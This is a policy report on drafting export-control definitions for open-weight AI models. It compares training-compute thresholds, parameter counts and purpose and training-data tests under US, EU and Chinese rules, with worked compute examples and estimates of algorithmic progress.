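# Defining which open AI models fall under export restrictions: training compute, intended purpose and training data as tests

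## Open models, export law and what a definition has to do

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Export control, a much older practice, requires exporters to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since January 2025, both the United States and China have tried to bring parts of AI under export control, but open models are hard to fit under these controls.

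A government that wants to restrict only some open models has to define in advance which ones it means. A rule against "dangerous models" would be too vague, because danger is hard to measure and developers need to know before release whether the rule applies. Drafters therefore look for a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the risk. The candidates are training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), the system's purpose, and its training data. Without a proxy, the government would have to test what a model can do or name the restricted models individually.

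### What a release gives away

A model's weights are the numbers that largely determine its output for a given input, such as a question. Finding good values for them is expensive, but copying them afterwards only requires copying a file. Many developers therefore keep the file on their own servers and give customers access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. They can then watch for misuse and cut off a customer's access.

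Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can change the model they download, as NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in a 2024 report on open models. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on new data, takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. Some other alterations, such as merging several models into one, need no new data at all. An adversary can also fine-tune away a model's safeguards and pass the result on. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, adds that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident, through small changes whose effects standard evaluations often miss. Users can also get around the safeguards of closed models with contrived prompts or by fine-tuning through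 an API, but NTIA judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

Users can also run the model on their own machines. Hospitals and banks like this because their data never leaves the building, but it also means nobody else sees what the model is doing. The developer cannot take the model back either. A hosting site can delete its copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the file can still share it. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button". Licence terms add little control. Meta's licence for its open models forbade military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

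An ordinary export goes to a recipient in a known country, so a government can allow exports to one country and refuse them to another. A model uploaded to a public website is available worldwide at once, so a government can permit or forbid the release but cannot limit it to allies.

### How export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes it to regulate exports of items under US jurisdiction and to restrict exports to particular foreign persons or for particular end uses.

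The core of the system is a list in which each entry describes a class of items, mostly by technical characteristics, under a code. The exporter decides whether its own product matches an entry, which practitioners call self-classification. If it does, the exporter checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination, and applies for one if so. An exporter who needs help working out the requirements may ask BIS (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Other controls depend on how the item will be used. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) summarises a November 2026 rule on advanced chips. The rule requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed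 country.

Self-classification affects the drafter's job more than any other part of the procedure does. The first person to apply the definition to a model will work for the company that built it, and will have access to the company's facts and a stake in the result.

What counts as an export is less settled for AI than for machine tools. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Both models were closed, so customers used them over the internet and never held the weights. Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, it switched the models off for everyone. The department had withdrawn the order by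 early July, according to a trade-law digest from a Shenzhen city agency, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). China's commerce ministry instead considers whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's premises would count, but letting foreigners use it through an API or an app would not. Publishing weights abroad is a transfer under both the US and Chinese approaches.

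American law nevertheless allows it, under a provision that long predates large AI models. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, defines the term broadly. Unclassified technology or software is "published" when it has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough. Published material falls outside the EAR, so it needs no licence under them. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*, a guide for programmers, uses this exclusion to explain why most open-source software is not export-controlled.

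The exclusion has also covered the act of publishing. An older edition of the official guidance, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, puts the case of a scientist who wants to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The scientist needs no licence, because the regulations do not reach technology "made public by the transaction in question". Carried over to AI, this produces an odd result. Suppose that the control list did cover a certain model's weights. A company would then need a licence to send them to one laboratory abroad, and none to give them to the whole world. (A model whose licence limits redistribution, as some do, arguably fails the "without restrictions" condition, which would make the less open release the one that the law can touch.)

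So a US control on open weights would need an exception to the exclusion, and there are precedents. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets certain criteria. Files posted online also stay under the EAR if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use them directly to produce particular firearms or parts on the control list. That description keeps the gun-file exception narrow, and nobody has yet written an equally precise one for a dangerous set of weights.

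### Where the law stands in late 2026

No US rule lists open weights. The only list entry that ever covered AI weights, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), applied only to certain advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster point out that this also removed the list entry. China has gone further, but only in a draft of 16 October 2026, in which its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The comment period ran to 15 November, and until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they export.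 The draft would have little effect on open models because it excludes whatever is already public and would give new open-source releases an automatic licence, which the exporter must apply for but receives almost at once.

### Three aims, three different tests

Governments restrict technology for different purposes, and the choice of proxy should depend on the purpose. Drafters who don't first identify their purposes tend to write a definition that serves none of them well.

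A government may restrict exports to deny a rival state an advantage. If the rival has its own laboratories, money and data centres, most open models give it nothing. It would benefit only from a model clearly better than the best it can build or obtain. In its November 2026 rule, BIS said that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, from weapons development to cyber-espionage. This concern is about a model's general capability, which suggests using training compute as the test, since models near the frontier have usually taken a great deal of compute to train.

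Another aim is to keep dangerous abilities from small groups, such as terrorist cells and criminal gangs, which cannot train large models themselves. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller and non-state actors may rely more heavily on open ones. For this aim, a single skill, such as helping with a pathogen or breaking into computer networks, matters more than general capability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A compact model with the same dangerous skill would therefore be more useful to a small group than a giant one. This aim calls for a test of the skill itself or, if that isn't possible, of the system's intended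 purpose. The Chinese ministry gave this aim as one of its own reasons. In answers to reporters published by the state broadcaster's news service (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026), its spokesperson warned of non-state actors getting hold of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and the draft would ban the export of that technology.

A government may also want to keep national technology or data at home. For that purpose, what went into a model and what a foreigner could extract from it or learn by studying it matter far more than what the model can do for a user. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese draft would prohibit the export of core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and cites analysts who spoke of preventing an outflow of core technologies. A training-data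 test directly addresses the concern about data. To protect know-how, the government would have to describe the technique it wants to keep.

Three hypothetical models show how far the aims diverge. A large company trains an enormous general-purpose model on public text. A university group fine-tunes a small model to help design pathogens. A national health service trains a mediocre model on every citizen's medical records. A compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a rule applies) would catch the company's model and miss the other two. A purpose test or a capability evaluation would catch the pathogen model, and might also catch the company's if it proved capable enough in biology. Only a training-data test would catch the health service's model, which poses no danger except to the patients.

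### Whether to restrict any open models at all

Much of the case for restriction is that releasing an open model can't be undone, whereas the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argue that this is no evidence of safety while capabilities keep rising. They also point out that developers lack common standards, so one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one with hardly any evaluation. The protection that voluntary restraint offers the public is therefore limited by the least careful developer able to build such a model. They propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed.

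That argument supports some check before release, but it does not show that export law should supply it. Just Security's article, published after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with its open R1 model, makes several points against export controls in particular. Developers would have to verify who their users are, which would end open access in any meaningful sense. Intermediaries and thieves would get round the controls, as smugglers already do with chips. And an export rule does little about misuse at home. The last point seems to me the strongest if the aim is to stop small groups, because a criminal in Ohio can get an American model without anyone exporting it.

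Restricting open models also puts their benefits at risk. Just Security counts at least 100,000 models built on Meta's Llama series alone. Free models win influence abroad. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's releases to the way the telecoms company Huawei won foreign markets. In Sharma's account, China gives the weights away, sells services around them and benefits from the dependence that results. A country that restricts its own open models leaves that influence to others. Restrictions may not even reduce the supply of such models, since Webster lists DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 among the capable Chinese models already free to download. Writing to NTIA in 2024, the data company Databricks argued that open weights should be allowed even for the most advanced models, and GitHub, which hosts software projects, concluded that the evidence then available did not justify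 government restrictions.

Just Security's article proposes judging each model together with its mode of release instead of using export controls. Developers would evaluate a model's risks against what people can already do with existing models. A model that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers, while a low-risk model would stay open to all. An industry body or a government agency would check the developers' judgement. This is close to what Özcan and colleagues want, and unlike a border control, it covers misuse at home as well as abroad. But somebody must still define which of the thousands of yearly releases need a full evaluation and what result makes a model high-risk. Since an export control on open weights amounts to a control on publication, the two approaches face much the same drafting problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model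 Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so the two approaches may also share a constitutional problem in the United States.

### Marginal risk

Both camps tend to argue in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. NTIA's 2024 report gives the most careful official definition, under which a risk must meet all three of the following conditions. It must be greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from lesser AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines. And it must be a risk that future open releases would add to the risk from those already available.

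Suppose a new open model can explain how a known computer virus works. The explanation adds no risk compared with closed models if a closed chatbot gives it to anyone who asks, and none compared with other technology if a textbook contains it. If last year's open models give it, a restriction on the new one comes too late. The new model adds risk only if it can do something harmful that these alternatives cannot do, or cannot do nearly as well or as cheaply.

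The concept keeps a government from restricting open models for dangers that it tolerates everywhere else. It can also mislead, because ten releases in a row may each pass the comparison by being only slightly more dangerous than the one before, while the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. NTIA partly addressed this by remarking that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The added risk also depends on who uses the model, since one that adds nothing for a state with its own laboratories may add a great deal for a group that has none.

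Measurement is the harder problem. NTIA pointed out that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence to justify a restriction may come too late for the restriction to work. Closed models can give regulators some warning. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. During such a lag, a regulator can learn from the closed models roughly what open ones will soon be able to do, but not which open model will do it first.

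### What to ask of a test

A usable test has to track the risk, produce a result before the model is released, be hard to game and stay useful over time. These requirements conflict with one another, and tracking the risk is harder than it looks because dangerous models are rare.

Suppose developers publish 1,000 open models in a year, 5 of them dangerous, and the government restricts every model that a test flags. If the test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones, it would flag 4 dangerous models and about 20 harmless ones. About one in six restricted models would be dangerous, and one dangerous model would remain unrestricted.

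A test that found all 5 dangerous models would barely change the proportion of restricted models that are dangerous, since it would still restrict about 20 harmless ones. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% does more, since the government would then restrict about 14 models, of which 4 are dangerous. The original test stops 4 dangerous releases but also blocks about 20 harmless ones, so it is worth using if the harm from an average dangerous release exceeds about five times the loss from blocking a harmless one. The harm from a model that could help start an epidemic would easily exceed that. If similar models are already free to download, a restriction prevents less harm, and the same test may not be worth using.

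The size of the pool also matters. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. If a pool of that size contained the same 5 dangerous models, a test with the same invented error rates would catch 4 of them and flag about 4,000 harmless models. A definition therefore needs an easy way to exclude most models before anyone examines the rest closely.

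A developer needs to know whether a model is restricted before releasing it, because nobody can act on the answer afterwards. A definition therefore works better if it relies on facts the developer has during training, such as how much compute it has used, rather than facts that emerge only after release. It also works better if it draws a clear line. In answers that 央视新闻 published, the Chinese ministry said that most of the technologies it wants to list come with explicit technical indicators, so that companies know where the boundary is.

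Developers classify their own models, so there is a danger that they will game the definition. They can stop just short of a numerical threshold or rewrite the description that determines whether a model is restricted. A test is harder to game when developers can escape it only by making the model less dangerous, or at least by giving up something they value. Buyers and users can also get around a rule, for instance by fine-tuning a permitted model until it does what a restricted one can do.

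It is hard to write a lasting definition because AI advances so quickly. A fixed definition that covers only today's best models will eventually cover ordinary ones, and every open release, at home or abroad, raises the baseline against which marginal risk is measured. The Chinese ministry has promised to remove technologies from its catalogue once they are no longer advanced, so how long the definition lasts depends on how promptly officials revise it.

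## Setting a training-compute threshold

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to set numerical thresholds for powerful AI models. A US executive order of 2023, the European Union's AI Act, the US export rule of January 2025 and China's draft catalogue of October 2026 each give a number of training operations above which a model is treated differently. Whether a model exceeds a threshold such as 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) depends on which operations developers must count.

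### Why lawmakers chose compute

The argument for compute rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes and comparing the results. A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. For a given design and training method, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, roughly

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. The improvement is steady but slow. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the removable part of the loss by about 11%.

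Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, base a detailed case for the test on this regularity. They argue that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because a more able model can do more harm in the wrong hands and because more people will come to rely on it. The relationship weakens at each step from compute to loss, capability and risk. Researchers have measured how loss depends on compute, but they know much less about when a falling loss brings a particular skill such as hacking. How much harm that skill does then depends on who has it and what defences they meet. Heim and Koessler accept this, and call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

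A training-compute threshold appeals largely because it is practical. A developer chooses a model's size and the amount of training data before training begins, so it can calculate the compute in advance, whereas it can evaluate capabilities only once there is a model to test. Because the cost of compute rises in proportion to its amount, a high threshold exempts small developers and nearly all open models without further examination.

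Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a less capable model, but this matters only for large cuts. On the curve above, a developer who planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 0.99 × 10^26 would see the removable loss rise by about 0.3%, which no user would notice. Stopping just short of the threshold is therefore easy, but it also does little damage, because the resulting model is almost the same as models the drafter has already decided not to restrict.

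Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold only as an initial filter. Crossing it should bring a model to the government's attention and require the developer to examine it, and the results should determine which precautions are necessary. They would also allow precautions based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift any that prove unnecessary. For open models, the regulator has to apply the filter before publication and should then quickly examine the model more closely, so that a harmless one is not delayed for long.

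### Estimating a model's compute

For language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. N is the number of active parameters, which are the parameters, or weights, that the model uses on any one token. In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters on each token. These mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into groups, called experts, and send each token through a few of them.

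The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. Two come from multiplying a number by the weight and adding the result to a running total, and about four more come from working out how to adjust the weight. The formula leaves out some other work, notably relating tokens to one another in long texts, so a full count is somewhat higher.

Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is

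6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

where FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that most AI training uses. On the same amount of data, a model would need about 560 billion active parameters to reach 10^26.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Training the example model at that speed would take about 4,800 of these chips ten weeks, and training a model at 10^26 operations in the same time would take about 53,000. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real run needs even more of them, and a university group would not cross the threshold by accident.

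These methods give different results, and Heim and Koessler note that no standard one exists. They think the details matter little, because the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold every year since 2010 and an error of a few percent is small by comparison. That may be enough for a ministry choosing a threshold, but the choice of method matters to a company whose model comes to 9.5 × 10^25 by one method and 10% more by another, because only the second figure is above the threshold. Since developers classify their own models, the rule should specify which method to use.

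### Choosing the number

The main thresholds differ less in size than in what they lead to.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence for a model above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Developer notifies the government and shares the results of safety tests | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Developer must notify, evaluate the model and reduce its risks | In force |
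| US export rule, entry 4E091 (January 2025) | 10^26 operations | Exporter needs a licence, unless the weights are public | Rescinded |
| China's draft catalogue (October 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Exporter needs a licence, which open releases get automatically | Draft |

According to Heim and Koessler, the 2023 order required companies to tell the government about training runs above the compute threshold, including planned ones, and to explain how they protected the model weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

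The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the others. If the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, they reach the EU's threshold about 20 months before they reach 10^26 FLOP. The lower number is easier to defend because crossing it does not stop a developer from releasing a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission and may argue in the notification that the model poses no such risk. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

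Open developers also lose an exemption at this threshold. Below it, the Act exempts those who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. Above the threshold, they have the same duties as closed developers, and some of those duties suit open models badly. For example, a developer who can't see what users do with a downloaded model will miss many of the incidents it is supposed to report. The example model, at 9 × 10^24, is about 10% below the threshold and would keep the exemption.

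玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state television, lists three of the numerical indicators in China's draft: more than 10^26 floating-point operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the world's top ten. Lawyers who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that officials had kept adjusting some of the AI entries to keep up with the industry since a first draft a few months earlier. The figures may change again, because 商务部 asked the public to comment on the indicators.

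For an open model, exceeding the Chinese threshold would require some paperwork but cause little delay. According to 玉渊谭天, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the temporary rules by 22 October and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. However, the paperwork suits a sale better than an open release, because 商务部 requires exporters to name the recipient and the destination country, and a model that anyone may download has no specific recipient or destination.

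Drafters should decide what crossing the threshold triggers before they choose the number. A threshold that is too low wastes some staff time if crossing it only requires a notification, but it keeps harmless models out of public use if crossing it bars publication. A threshold that bars publication therefore has to be higher, or a closer examination of the model has to follow.

### Which operations count

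Modern training begins with pretraining, in which the model is trained on a huge amount of text. This stage has traditionally used almost all the compute. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Some of the training data may also be synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it.

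Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage that Heim and Koessler quote, counts compute from every activity "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, for three reasons. The scaling laws that justify a threshold describe pretraining compute. The later stages add little, usually around 1% and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often after its original developer no longer controls it, so somebody would have to keep recalculating the total.

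The second reason has weakened the most, because developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024, especially for models that reason at length before they answer. Even at the older figures, later training stages can push a model over a threshold. If they added 14% to the example model, its total would rise from 9 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 and cross the EU's threshold.

Generating synthetic data can add even more compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since the model generating the data isn't being trained. If a larger model with 500 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens for the example model to train on, that takes 10^25 operations, more than the example model's own training. Excluding these operations would let a developer leave much of the compute out of its total, but including them would be difficult for a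 developer who downloads a ready-made synthetic dataset and may not know how much compute went into it. A workable compromise is to count only the compute used for synthetic data that the developer generated or paid for.

No method of counting training compute captures how much the stages after pretraining improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these stages can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. With a 20-fold gain, the example model would perform like one pretrained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, though its developer may have used only a few percent more compute. Including that extra compute makes the total complete but hardly changes it as a measure of capability.

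The case for the broader count is that it is harder to game. The names of the training stages are conventions, so if only pretraining counts toward the threshold, a company will relabel the last part of its pretraining as fine-tuning. Recital 111 avoids this by counting activities by their purpose. It stops counting at deployment, which also works well for open models because publication separates the developer's own training from everything users do later. Drafters should still specify whether abandoned runs and small experiments count, since these use a great deal of compute but contribute nothing to the released model's weights.

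A compute threshold also has to define which operations count. The EU's text refers to floating-point operations, and 玉渊谭天 describes the Chinese figure in the same terms. Heim and Koessler prefer the general term "operations", because training may one day rely on integers (whole numbers) or on something else. The broader term has no drawback for the drafter and closes a possible gap.

### The US rule on model weights

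BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 was the only US measure to use a training-compute threshold to control the export of model weights. It added an entry to the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. According to *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the entry covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computational operations in training.

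For models above the threshold, *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence outside a favoured group of countries and the companies based in them. The rule was milder on "deemed exports", the US legal term for showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Companies headquartered in a favoured country needed no licence to share weights with their permanent regular employees. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which covered any foreign person, had no such exemption for ordinary staff and customers.

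The entry also covered models trained outside the United States. A foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the new version restricted the sale of model weights developed with US-origin chips, wherever the developer was. Nearly all leading models then ran on such chips, so the threshold applied to much of the world's AI industry.

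BIS also gave cloud companies a part in enforcement. It added a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges an exporter to look more closely, for anyone supplying certain foreign-owned customers with computing services to train a model covered by 4E091. Faegre Drinker describes the case that worried BIS, in which a US cloud provider trains a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and hands over the weights, which the subsidiary could then send to its parent. A compute threshold suits this kind of check because the provider knows roughly how much computing it has sold, even if it never sees the model.

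None of this applied to open weights. The legal reason, according to ArentFox Schiff, was that the EAR excludes published software and technology. Caixin Global also reported a policy reason, a judgement that the economic and social benefits of advanced open models outweighed the threats. Such a judgement can change with the next release, but BIS would still have needed an exception to the exclusion before it could control open weights.

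The entry was never tested in practice, because no exporter ever had to comply with its threshold. BIS (2025) made the rule effective on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply with most of it. By the time that period ended in mid-May, BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was formally rescinded in November 2026. Nobody therefore knows how well companies would have classified their own models, or how many licences BIS would have granted.

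### Models built on other models

Most open models are modified versions of a few large ones, so a compute rule has to specify how much of the original's compute counts toward a modified version. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a hobbyist fine-tunes it with 10^20. If the total counts, the hobbyist's model is restricted. If only the new operations count, the first developer can evade the rule by keeping the original private, fine-tuning it slightly and publishing the result as a low-compute model.

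The US rule dealt with this by exempting only models derived from open ones. In ArentFox Schiff's summary, 4E091 did not cover a closed model built on an open-weight model unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts. One was 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The other was 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. (A drafter who wants to copy the test should take the wording from the Federal Register, at 90 FR 4544, which BIS made the controlling version.)

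Suppose the most advanced open model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A quarter of that is 2.25 × 10^25, which is less than the fixed amount of 2.5 × 10^25, so the fixed amount applies. If a company downloads the model and privately adds 2 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. That is over the main threshold of 10^26, but the company needs no licence because its own contribution is below the fixed amount. It would need one if it added 3 × 10^25. Once an open model passes the main threshold, a quarter of its compute exceeds the fixed amount, so the 25% limit applies instead. With an open model of 4 × 10^26, companies could add up to 10^26 operations without a licence.

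A compute threshold that rises with the size of the best open model ties the rule to marginal risk, because when foreigners can already download the base model, only what a company added to it is new to them. However, a single very large open release, possibly by a foreign developer, would loosen the control for everyone.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For the example model, that is 3 × 10^24 operations. If the company can't find out the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model in the systemic-risk class. The EU approach therefore covers much smaller modifications than the American one, although it imposes duties rather than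 a licence requirement.

Removing a model's safeguards or teaching it a narrow dangerous skill takes far less compute than a quarter or a third of the original training, so neither allowance would prevent it. The allowances do spare thousands of harmless modified models from review. A rule for open models could work the same way, exempting small modifications of models that are already lawfully public. For a modified version of an unpublished model, the rule would count all the compute used to train the original as well as the compute used to modify it.

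### Counting parameters instead

China's draft also uses a simpler measure of size, parameter count. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the export of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Parameter count has some advantages over compute. The developer fixes it before training starts, it needs no formula, and anyone who downloads a published model can check it, whereas the file does not record how much compute was used to train the model.

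But parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute a model's training took. If the example model had slightly more than 2 trillion parameters in total, with 50 billion still active for each token, it would exceed the Chinese threshold. Its training compute would still be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, only 9% of 10^26, because the formula uses active parameters. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same 30 trillion tokens, would take eight times as much compute, 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the parameter test would not restrict it because it has only about a fifth as many parameters.

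The example is close to a real model. 快科技's *全国产算力跑通！零NVIDIA含量* (2026) reports that LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. A model of that design would have to train on almost 350 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pretraining, more than ten times the supply in the example. Yet 快科技 also reports that developers rated its core abilities as an agent close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from Anthropic. LongCat-2.0 falls below the 2-trillion-parameter line, but other Chinese models exceed it. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. The draft would not cover the existing version of Kimi K3, because its weights are already public.

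A drafter who uses both measures must decide how to combine them. If exceeding either threshold is enough, the example model with 2 trillion parameters needs a licence even though its training compute is modest. If a model must exceed both, the example model doesn't need one, and neither does any other mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters and an ordinary amount of training data. 财新网 mentions the parameter threshold by itself, which suggests that exceeding it may be enough to require a licence. The drafter must also specify whether "parameters" means total or active parameters, because a limit of 2 trillion active parameters would exempt the example model, which has only a fortieth as many.

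A parameter threshold is also easier to evade than a compute threshold. A developer planning a model of 2.05 trillion parameters can leave out a few experts and train the rest for longer. The resulting model would be about as capable but legally unrestricted. Total size affects who can use a model, because all the weights must be held in memory even if few are active at once. A parameter threshold therefore tends to catch models that need expensive hardware and miss the compact ones that suit small groups.

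## Where a compute threshold catches too much or too little

Training compute is only loosely related to danger, so a compute threshold will restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. On Epoch AI's capability score, which combines the results of many standard tests, Grok 4 scores 147 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. Grok 4 is a closed model that the US company xAI released in July 2025. Kimi K2.5 is an open model, which anyone can download, that the Chinese company Moonshot released about six months later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train and Kimi K2.5 only 5.8 × 10^24. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore cover Grok 4 but miss Kimi K2.5, even though the two are about equally capable.

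### Better algorithms and data

The compute needed for a given ability falls as developers improve their training methods and prepare better data. If it falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A threshold set at 10^26 to catch that ability would soon miss most new models that have it.

Researchers disagree about the real rate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. The most recent survey of the evidence, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true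 rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its estimate includes the stages after pretraining.

Some estimates are more extreme. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and the model's size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a US institute that studies AI risk, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. A reader's comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models look efficient by comparison. The objection is a good one if the aim is to measure scientific progress, but it is less reassuring to someone drafting a threshold, because the rule still fails if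 an inefficient developer crosses the threshold and a more efficient one soon matches its model without crossing it, even using ordinary methods.

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends heavily on the rate assumed, as the table shows for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
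|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
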